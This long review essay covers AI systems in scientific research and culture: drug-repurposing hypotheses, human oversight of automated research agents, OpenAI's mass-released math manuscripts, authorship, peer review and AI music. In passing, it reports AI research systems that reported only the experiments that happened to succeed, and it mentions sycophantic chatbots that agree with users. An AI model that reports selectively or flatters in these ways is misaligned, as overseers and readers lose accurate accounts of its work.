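Experiments test Co-Scientist's suggestions better than ratings do. The team asked it to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five candidates from its top 30, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of the three, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial on patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease, but the study did not test this.

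The team then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration needed for half the maximum effect, so a lower number means a stronger drug.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, non-cancerous comparison | 180 |
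| HL-60 leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 leukaemia | 1,750 |

The KG-1a result is promising because the drug harmed those cancer cells at an eighteenth of the dose that harmed the comparison cells. But it took a higher dose to harm two of the four leukaemia types than to harm the comparison cells, so the drug might help some patients and poison others. Gottweis and colleagues also stress that a drug that works in a dish may not work in a person.

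In a second project, on liver scarring, experts chose three of Co-Scientist's top hypotheses. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025) reports that two of the three recommended drug types reduced scarring in laboratory tests. The researchers also tested two targets they had picked from the literature themselves, and neither reduced scarring. That favours Co-Scientist, though five targets are too few for a firm comparison. Gottweis and colleagues report no such comparison for the leukaemia drugs, so it is harder to say how much Co-Scientist contributed there.

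The third project tested whether Co-Scientist could rediscover a finding. Microbiologists had worked out how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between bacterial species, but had not yet published the answer. They gave Co-Scientist the question and minimal background, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs. This is impressive, but the researchers had already done one of the hardest parts, finding a question with an interesting answer.

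### How much human help do the systems need?

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared different amounts of human involvement in a system that also goes from idea to paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics in each of seven modes, and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| When people intervened | Valid papers | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
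| Never | 8 | 2 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5 |
| At six key decisions | 8 | 7 |
| Between all phases | 7 | 3 |
| At every step | 10 | 5 |
| Only before the experiments | 8 | 3 |
| Only after the experiments | 6 | 3 |

Human help at the six key decisions worked better than approval of every step. Liu and colleagues think that routine approvals add little information, while advice on the design and the final claims prevents the worst mistakes. Each mode was tested on ten topics, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between two accepted papers and seven is harder to dismiss. The paper gives conflicting counts of how often people intervened in some modes, so we can't tell from it how much expert time the better results required.

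One topic shows how an expert can help. The system had to compare eight ways of estimating how well a model will work on new data. Running alone, it reported the same result for all eight, which made the comparison worthless. Its software for catching invented numbers did not flag the results, because the experiment had produced them. When a person told the system to check whether the methods gave different results, it produced a usable comparison.

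Newer models still need such help. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The success rate for long tasks is therefore a poor measure of how often the agents could have succeeded without help.

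In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents less clearly defined work. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. But the results resemble those of AutoResearchClaw, which often produced code that ran but was weakest in its conclusions.

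### Why do some fields move faster?

Progress depends heavily on how quickly and cheaply a system can detect its mistakes. In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant can check a formal proof within seconds and locate any faulty step. Many of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with formal proofs of this kind. Code is nearly as easy to check, because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

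Research in the physical sciences is slower. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of new battery materials in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. A computer simulation of a material takes hours and only estimates whether it is stable. Making the material can take months, and chemists may then disagree about what the measurements mean. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time the results were published. Studies of people are also slow, because researchers have to recruit participants and wait for their answers.

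A simple formula shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share *p* of a project's work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose AI does reading, coding and writing ten times faster than people. A software study in which these tasks take 90 per cent of the time would finish 5.3 times sooner. A laboratory study in which they take 20 per cent would finish only 1.2 times sooner, and even infinitely fast AI could not raise that above 1.25.

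The formula assumes that the number of experiments stays the same. If Co-Scientist's suggestions let a laboratory test five drugs instead of five hundred, the saving would be much larger. Robots can also shorten the experiments. Eve, Adam's successor, combined automated drug screening with software that used each round of results to choose the next compounds to test.

Checks that are easy to run also have limits. A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is important. The code that produced AutoResearchClaw's eight identical results ran without crashing.

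### Are present systems unsuited to discovery?

Bisht and colleagues argue that today's systems make good assistants but can't discover things on their own in the natural sciences, and that larger models and better software around them won't be enough to change this. One reason they give is that people still choose the problems, and AI tools push them towards those with plenty of data and an easy measure of success. In battery research, for example, it is easier to optimise how well a material conducts than to ensure that a factory could produce or recycle it.

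Bisht and colleagues also blame the training data. Journals publish few failed experiments, and laboratory workers never write down much of what they know. A model trained on published papers therefore learns little about when to abandon an idea. They cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures outperformed experienced chemists at predicting how to make certain compounds. That result supports their diagnosis, but also suggests that the problem would shrink if laboratories shared their failures.

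In their own experiment, they measured how varied AI-generated hypotheses are. They gave 12 leading models from four companies 102 recent papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. In biology the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. A laboratory that consults several chatbots therefore gets fewer additional ideas than it might expect.

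Bisht and colleagues suspect that preference training causes this by rewarding answers that fit what most people already believe. But human scientists who start from the same paper may also think of similar extensions, so showing that models are unusually narrow would require comparing the two.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They think science now produces more information than people can process, and that human intuition leaves most possible theories unexamined. In their view, groups of AI agents could generate these theories, criticise them and test them against data at a scale no research team could match. Their example is Denario, a system some of them helped build. In a controlled demonstration, it identified hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity physically sensible.

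Jimenez and colleagues accept that a language model alone can't reason reliably over a long investigation, but believe that agents with tools and distinct roles can overcome this limitation. Bisht and colleagues reply that a critic agent can only choose among ideas the underlying model has already produced. They cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which the choice of model explained 41.4 per cent of the variation in success, while the surrounding software explained only 1.5 per cent. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs.

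AutoResearchClaw's results, by contrast, show that the software around a language model matters for finishing experiments and drawing conclusions that fit the data. Running without human help on the same language model as the AI Scientist v2, it scored 0.596 on a test of 25 machine-learning topics, compared with 0.419 for the AI Scientist v2. When Liu and colleagues removed the debates between its agents, the average quality of its papers fell from 5.62 to 4.25 out of 10. These scores don't show whether the software also leads to more original ideas.

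In practice, the two camps want similar things for now. Jimenez and colleagues say full AI scientists don't exist yet, and they expect people to keep framing the questions and deciding which results matter. Even Denario's success fits Bisht's description of an assistant, since a person set the problem. King is more optimistic. He thinks all the necessary components exist, that the remaining difficulty is integrating them, and that the field is ahead of schedule to automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050.

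The sharper disagreement is about what to fix first. Jimenez and colleagues want to develop the systems and reform the institutions around them at the same time. They want limits on which experiments an agent may start, records of what it did, and safety tests before anyone connects it to dangerous chemistry or biology. They also want funders and journals to reward understanding more than the number of papers, because they fear that researchers who leave the hard thinking to AI will lose the ability to do it.

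Bisht and colleagues propose changing the systems themselves, by training models against scientific simulators and giving them a lasting record of claims, with a confidence level for each, that every new result would update. They also propose a public register in which every AI system would have to enter its hypothesis before testing it. A developer could automate these entries with a few lines of code. The register would make it harder to report only the experiments that happened to succeed, as the systems in Luo's tests did, and its records of failed experiments would provide some of the training data that journals leave out.

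## Who vouches for research done by AI, and how does it change science?

People still vouch for research done by AI, because journals accept only people as authors. But the person who signs a paper may be unable to defend what a model contributed, and companies now release AI-generated results faster than experts can check them. AI also seems to help individual scientists' careers more than it widens the range of topics that science covers.

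### Why journals refuse AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria many journals follow, expects authors to contribute to the work, approve the final version and agree to answer for it. An AI system can contribute, but its approval would mean little and, as with government advice, it can't answer for the result. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* that the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, doesn't accept AI systems as authors because they can't hold ethical or legal responsibility. They note that this rule is awkward when an AI system supplies the main idea, because the person who signs the paper becomes something like the system's ghostwriter.

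The philosopher Neil Levy has challenged the reasoning behind the rule. In a large collaboration, often nobody can answer for the whole paper, since the statistician may not understand the chemistry. If this doesn't disqualify the human authors, it is hard to see why it should disqualify an AI system.

Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, replies by developing an option Levy himself considers, asking authors to answer only for their own contributions. A statistician, for example, would have to defend the statistics but not the chemistry. Mirończuk thinks an AI system fails even this narrower requirement, because it can't understand or defend a claim and isn't the kind of agent that can bear responsibility. His point about responsibility is more convincing. A model can often produce a competent defence of a claim, whether or not it understands the claim, but nobody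 can hold it to that defence afterwards.

### Is disclosure enough?

Many journals let authors use AI if they disclose it, but few authors report using it. Mirończuk cites a study by He and Bu (2026), who found that about 70 per cent of the journals they examined had a policy on AI, while only about 0.1 per cent of papers published since 2023 disclosed any use. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, but other signs suggested that actual use was far more common.

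Authors may not disclose that they used AI because doing so could make people trust them less. In an experiment with 402 members of the American public, participants trusted a researcher less when she delegated part of her work to a language model than when she delegated it to a PhD student, and they expected the results to be less accurate. Participants didn't know whether she had checked the model's output, and editors might judge her differently.

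Mirończuk's main argument is that even full disclosure of AI use would not show whether an author has the "authorial warrant" she needs, which is the ability to understand, justify and defend each claim in her part of the paper. Suppose an economist studying whether a housing subsidy raised rents asks a model to find relevant papers, then reads and judges each one herself. Mirończuk calls this routine delegation. She also asks the model which towns without the subsidy to use for comparison, and adopts its list. He calls this cognitive delegation, because the choice of towns could determine whether rents seem to have risen. She could truthfully report both uses in a single line, but readers would not learn from it whether she can explain why the model's towns are a fair comparison.

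She needs to have tested the work in a way that suits the task, for example by repeating the analysis with other towns, even if she couldn't have done it alone. Mirończuk thinks the best test of warrant is to question the author, as examiners do when a student defends a thesis and reviewers do when they ask for revisions. He admits that nobody has yet tried his proposals. They suit a supervisor with four doctoral students better than a journal with thousands of submissions, since questioning people takes time and journals are already short of reviewers.

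### Identifiers and records

A more mechanical proposal would at least show who is responsible. Most researchers have an ORCID, a permanent number that links them to their publications, but only people can get one. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a similar number for AI scientists. To register a system, a person would have to log in with their own ORCID. The public record would name that person, the underlying model and its version, so a journal that found invented data in a paper would know whom to ask.

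An earlier experiment by the two men and a colleague, called Project Rachel, showed why this might be necessary. They created an AI identity that published more than a dozen papers, collected citations and was invited by a journal to review a paper. Nothing in the databases distinguished "Rachel" from a human scientist.

AICID exists only as an early prototype, and operators have a good reason not to register their systems, since Vidal and Monperrus tell publishers that they could use the number to reject AI-written manuscripts on arrival. The operator also decides whether a system keeps its number after a change of model, so a new model could inherit the reputation of an old one. The number identifies a responsible person but doesn't show that this person understands the paper.

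Records of how a system reached its result would help more with that. King wants AI scientists to keep a full history of where each result came from. The experiment by Luo and colleagues supports him, since their automated auditor caught far more flaws when it had the logs and code than when it had only the paper. A journal could require authors to deposit the data, code, prompts and discarded results together, though someone would still have to look through them.

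### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model produced them in an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results followed one fixed procedure and took on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

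About 42 per cent of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant. People would have to check the remaining families, roughly 216, by reading. If each took one expert a month, checking them would take 18 years of expert time, whereas the model's part of the work on all 372 families comes to about 1,100 hours of computing at the average rate.

Errors appeared within a day, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two relied on that argument. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but nobody had thoroughly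 checked the rest by then.

Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error spread to several manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked results first. Errors could also spread to some of the most important claims. One manuscript addresses the famous question of whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release that no one had confirmed.

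### What a machine-checked proof establishes

To check a proof in Lean, someone first has to translate the theorem and the argument into the formal language. A small program then confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier steps. If it accepts the last step, the theorem follows, unless the program has a bug. It checks step 50,000 as thoroughly as the first, which no human referee can do.

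Lean checks a proof of the theorem as someone typed it, which may not be the theorem people care about. For example, mathematicians have long wondered whether there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A correct formal version would state that for every number *n* there is a larger number *p* such that *p* is prime and *p* + 2 is prime. If someone typed "or" instead of "and", the statement would follow from the ancient Greek proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept this proof, and someone could mistakenly announce in a press release that the twin prime problem had been solved. A formal proof can also assume an unproved result, so a person has to read the list of assumptions as well as the statement.

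Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this should be easy for some results. The most celebrated one concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model produced a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This would mean that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^16 this is about 10^14, while the unproved Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to about 10^8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so an expert can read it in minutes even though the paper has 199 pages.

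A paper's argument can also differ from the formal proof that accompanies it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two separate proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the proof that mathematicians read in the paper.

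Lean also cannot establish whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

### What the experts made of it

Other mathematicians have checked the collection piece by piece and reached different verdicts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs that weren't checked in Lean will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found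 that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones did. Michael Douglas of Harvard University believes the release began a new era for mathematics.

Even a correct paper is hard to vouch for if it is unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on OpenAI's list and tried to read the solution. He told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it in the bin. Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and its answer described the result as "a serious hallucination". One OpenAI model had written the proof and another had rejected it, so a human expert would have to find out which was wrong.

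Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues put the success rate at 372 out of 4,000, or 9 per cent, well below the 45 per cent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Even the 9 per cent is uncertain, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of those may be wrong. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, because they seemed too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. That would make the solutions less impressive, since the model could have picked problems that suited its methods.

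OpenAI changed its approach for three further results on 26 October, inviting outside experts to examine two of them. A day earlier, however, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence had advised companies against choosing their own reviewers. This independent panel, formed after an approach from OpenAI, warned of unequal access, biased selection and borrowed reputation, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. One result would overturn a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and the experts who examined it included two of the people who had proposed the hypothesis. The experts wrote in an open letter that their participation did not certify the result. One said that they had signed no confidentiality agreement and would not be paid.

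OpenAI was more secretive about the physics result. It claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. On his blog, in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit of Columbia University complained that the announcement didn't define "existence". He suspected at first that the proof covered only a small volume of space, until a commenter persuaded him that OpenAI seemed to be claiming more. Even a specialist had to guess what the company claimed to have proved, and outsiders can't rely much on a successful Lean check of a statement they can't read.

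### Who gets the credit?

Since AI systems can't be authors, companies have had to devise their own way of taking responsibility for AI research. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which announced earlier results, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but declined to claim human authorship, because the model had produced the arguments. This is honest, and a company can withdraw a paper as well as a person can. But readers can expect an ordinary author to explain why a proof works, and there may be nobody who can do that for these proofs.

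It also leaves open what the company owes to people whose ideas the model used. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. More than 8,000 people signed a statement by mathematicians that criticised OpenAI for announcing its result too quickly to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

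Such disputes could arise in any field where researchers discuss unpublished work with a chatbot. Suppose a group of biologists tells a model what they have found about an enzyme, and the model's developer later announces that the model helped discover how the enzyme works. Both the biologists and the model may have contributed, so to divide the credit fairly, an outsider would need to know what the biologists told the model, when they told it, and what the model added. A dated record of prompts and answers could settle much of this, but the biologists might not want to publish their unfinished ideas, and the developer might hold the most complete copy.

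Fear of losing credit already affects how researchers work. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that in October, three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result because of a rumour that an AI system had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the biggest problems in their field. Researchers have always raced one another, but a team that fears a rival with a large data centre may publish before checking its work, or stop discussing ideas with colleagues and chatbots.

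### The strain on peer review

Journals and conferences depend on volunteers to check papers, and with AI, writing a paper takes much less work than checking one. Salatino and colleagues report that the International Conference on Machine Learning had 33,540 active abstracts just after its deadline in January 2026. If each abstract became a full paper that needed three reviews, and each reviewer wrote five reviews, the conference would need about 20,000 reviewers.

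Many reviewers seem to use AI themselves. Salatino and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that AI may have written 21 per cent of the reviews at another leading conference, ICLR. The figure is an estimate, because AI text can't be recognised with certainty. The evidence that reviewers miss obvious faults is firmer. In 2025 the NeurIPS conference accepted more than 50 papers that together contained hundreds of invented references, and the papers' authors have faced few consequences.

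Mirończuk cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics in which more than 60 per cent opposed letting AI write the first review of a paper, but 57 per cent accepted its use to help a human reviewer, for example by answering questions about the manuscript. Many conferences and funders forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to AI tools because the work is confidential. Salatino and colleagues also object to AI reviews on practical grounds, because authors can get one before they submit. An editor who then receives the same tool's review from a reviewer learns nothing the author didn't already know. A Stanford tool that offers such reviews processed more than 20,000 papers in its first week.

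The most direct test of AI reviewing was Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025. Every paper had to have an AI system as its main author, and AI systems also reviewed the papers. The conference accepted 48 of more than 300 submissions. The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who looked at some of the papers, found them technically correct but neither interesting nor important. The human co-author of one accepted paper, on towing fees in San Francisco, said the AI kept giving the wrong date for a rule change, an error she discovered only by checking the original source. An AI reviewer that reads only the paper would probably miss such a mistake. The conference shows that AI systems can run the whole process of submission and review, but acceptance by AI reviewers is weak evidence that a paper is good, particularly as the automated reviewer that Lu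 and colleagues built was so lenient.

Outside mathematics and computing, reviewers are only part of the problem. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that as generating ideas becomes almost effortless, science will run short of the means to test them. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, and clinical trials already struggle to recruit patients. If AI systems propose treatments for ever more specific groups, each trial will have fewer patients to draw on. Tomašev and colleagues propose using markets to decide which ideas get tested, which would give whoever sets the prices great influence over what science finds out.

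### Do scientists gain while science narrows?

The largest study of how AI affects research found benefits for individual scientists but a narrower focus for science as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and trained a language model to identify research that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

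The research that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another 22 per cent less. A likely reason is that AI tools work best where data is already plentiful. If most researchers move to such areas, each may do well while questions with little data go unstudied.

The study compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, so it can't establish that AI caused these differences. A well-funded laboratory, for example, can afford both programmers and more experiments. If the scientists who took up AI had already been publishing three times as much as their colleagues, the comparison would give about the same ratio even if AI had no effect. The narrowing has a similar problem, because fields with a lot of data may have been narrower before AI arrived.

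The results also provide little evidence about AI scientists or chatbots, because the papers go back decades and most of the AI in them was software for jobs such as classifying images or predicting structures. A biologist who had a chatbot write her introduction wouldn't count as an AI user if her abstract didn't mention it. A narrower focus isn't always bad, since researchers may crowd into an area because it has become promising. Even so, a funder could reasonably reserve some money for questions that AI tools handle badly, since little would be lost if Hao and colleagues are wrong about the cause.

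### Do scientists understand less than they think?

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett think the greater danger is that scientists won't notice what they are missing. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), they argue that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more but understand less. People tend to overestimate their own understanding when they have access to someone else's knowledge, and a machine that is fluent and seems objective may strengthen this tendency.

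They describe three illusions that could easily mislead the economist studying rents. If a model predicts rents accurately, she may believe she understands why rents rise, when she only knows that they will. She may also believe she has considered every plausible explanation, when she has considered only those her tools can test. For example, a model trained on online advertisements has no data on flats that people let to relatives. Finally, she may think the model is objective, although it reflects the choices of the people who built it and collected its data. If thousands of researchers use the same tools, they will share these blind spots, and fewer colleagues will be using other methods that could reveal them.

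This argument is about what could happen, and there is little direct evidence for it. Mirończuk reviews several studies of learning, including a randomised trial in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did worse on a test 45 days later than those who had studied in traditional ways. But students learning a subject differ from scientists who already know it, and poor memory isn't the same as false confidence.

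One reply is that scientists have always depended on things they don't fully understand. A biologist may trust a microscope without knowing any optics, and a co-author's analysis without knowing any statistics. Messeri and Crockett can accept this, because a biologist who knows that she doesn't understand optics is under no illusion that she does. The co-author can also correct her if she misunderstands the statistics. A chatbot might do so too, but a sycophantic one would be more likely to agree with her.

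Another reply is that results can matter more than understanding. Salatino and colleagues point out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. They also ask whether people would refuse a cancer cure that worked in trials but that no one could explain, and few patients would. This reply is less convincing for mathematics, where the answer is often less useful than the methods people develop to find it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* notes that work on hard problems can reveal connections between fields and inspire new questions.

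The effect of AI depends on how people use it. In an experiment by Wong and Qiu (2026), which Mirończuk describes, people who used ChatGPT freely did better on a creative task but lost this advantage when they later had to work alone. Those who first wrote down their own ideas and then used ChatGPT to improve them did best on the later task. The experiment covered only one kind of problem, but a laboratory could easily ask researchers to write down their hypothesis before they consult a model.

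Researchers can also test their understanding directly. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on its mathematical results. If a mathematician could explain the 199-page zeta proof at a blackboard without a model's help, and answer her colleagues' questions, she would have good reason to think she understood it.

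## How do AI systems take part in making culture?

AI systems produce songs, stories and images for sale, help people make their own, and influence which works audiences come across. Audiences often can't tell AI work from human work, but on average they like a story slightly less if they believe a machine wrote it. Stories written with AI help tend to be better, but also more similar to each other. Under American law a machine can't be an author, and judges disagree about when developers may train models on books and music without permission.

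AI systems can play separate roles in making culture by producing works, helping people produce them, or selecting which works to show people. A song generator such as Suno produces a work when it turns a one-line request into a finished track. A chatbot helps produce a work when it suggests plots to a novelist. A streaming service's recommendation software selects songs to suggest to listeners, which affects what they hear and therefore which musicians can earn a living.

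*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) places these functions in a theory of how culture evolves. People invent new variants of songs, stories and customs (variation), pass them on by teaching and imitating one another (transmission), and adopt some while forgetting others (selection). The paper argues that machines now take part in all three processes. A song generator adds variants, a chatbot transmits what it learned from its training data, and recommendation software selects what to show people. One system can do several of these at once. If a songwriter asks a chatbot for five ideas for a song about eviction, it supplies five variants and also takes part in selection, by steering her away from the ideas it left out.

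### A band, a novel and a film

Infobae's *Deezer ya registra más de 90.000 nuevas canciones creadas por IA* (2026) reports that the Velvet Sundown, a fictitious band, collected more than a million plays on streaming services in the summer of 2025 before its creators acknowledged using AI. Its revised Spotify profile described it as a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", so somebody presumably wrote the requests and chose which songs to release, though listeners had no reason to ask who until the AI use was disclosed.

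The Japanese novelist Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize in January 2024 for the novel published in English as *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. After winning, she said that about 5 per cent of the book quoted ChatGPT word for word. She later explained that these passages were a chatbot's replies to a character.

The best-known case in film is *The Brutalist*, whose editor, Dávid Jancsó, revealed in January 2025 that his team had used AI voice software to correct individual sounds in Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones's Hungarian dialogue. The director, Brady Corbet, replied to critics that the performances were the actors' own and that nobody had altered the English dialogue. Brody won the Oscar for best actor that March. A month later, the Academy announced that using AI tools neither helps nor harms a film's chances of a nomination, and told voters to consider how central a human was to the creative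 work.

Kudan and Jancsó used AI as a tool or assistant and could say which parts came from software. The Velvet Sundown's songs came closer to being fully delegated to AI, and listeners had nobody to ask about them.

### How much AI music do people hear?

The most detailed figures come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run its own AI detector since the start of 2025. Infobae and Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* report how many fully AI-generated tracks the service received.

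| Month | AI tracks per day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

These figures imply that Deezer received about 75,000 to 100,000 other tracks a day throughout the period. The AI tracks therefore added to the others rather than replacing them, although some of the others may have been made partly with AI.

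People listen to very little AI music. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it gets 1 to 3 per cent of Deezer's streams, and that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads tracks and has software play them repeatedly to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those are fake, plays of AI music by real people make up only about 0.3 per cent of all streams.

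That isn't a pure measure of demand, because listeners mostly have to search for AI tracks, which Deezer keeps out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Most streaming fraud doesn't involve AI music. According to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*, 8 per cent of Deezer's streams are fraudulent, and on the assumptions above AI tracks would account for only 1.7 of those percentage points.

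Fake streams cost musicians money because streaming services usually pay royalties from a shared pool, as the law firm Venable (2026) explains. If a service distributes 1 million euros across 200 million real streams, each stream earns half a cent. Adding 20 million undetected fake streams lowers the payment to 0.45 cents per stream, and about 91,000 euros goes to the fraudsters. Deezer does not pay royalties on the fake streams it detects. In July 2026 it announced that it would also remove AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

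All this depends on the detector. Clubic's *Musique générée par IA* reports Deezer's claim that its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. With 90,000 other tracks arriving each day, it could still wrongly flag nearly nine a day, or more than 3,000 a year, and Deezer stops recommending flagged tracks. Deezer also sells the detector to other companies, so it has an interest in presenting it as accurate and in drawing attention to the problem.

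### Can audiences tell the difference?

Deezer's best-known statistic comes from a blind test that the polling company Ipsos ran in 2025 as part of a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Participants heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97 per cent failed to classify all three correctly. If they had tossed a coin for each song, about 12.5 per cent would have got all three right, rather than 3 per cent. Either something about the songs misled listeners, or the test allowed answers such as "don't know". The result supports the claim that most people can't reliably recognise AI songs, but it gives little indication of how often they are wrong.

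*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) compared AI songs with recordings that independent artists made before commercial song generators existed. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing at which one was AI. Random pairs may be a hard test, since someone who hears a folk song next to a dance track can't easily tell which differences come from the genre and which from AI.

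People's guesses about whether a human composed a piece may also depend on whether they like it. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports that, among listeners who were not told which pieces were AI-generated, 94.1 per cent of those who preferred the AI calm piece believed a human had composed it. The study concludes that these listeners preferred music they thought was human. But they may instead have assumed that a piece they enjoyed must be human. Of those who correctly identified the calm pieces, only 14.3 per cent preferred the AI one, but this group was so small that the figure may represent a single listener.

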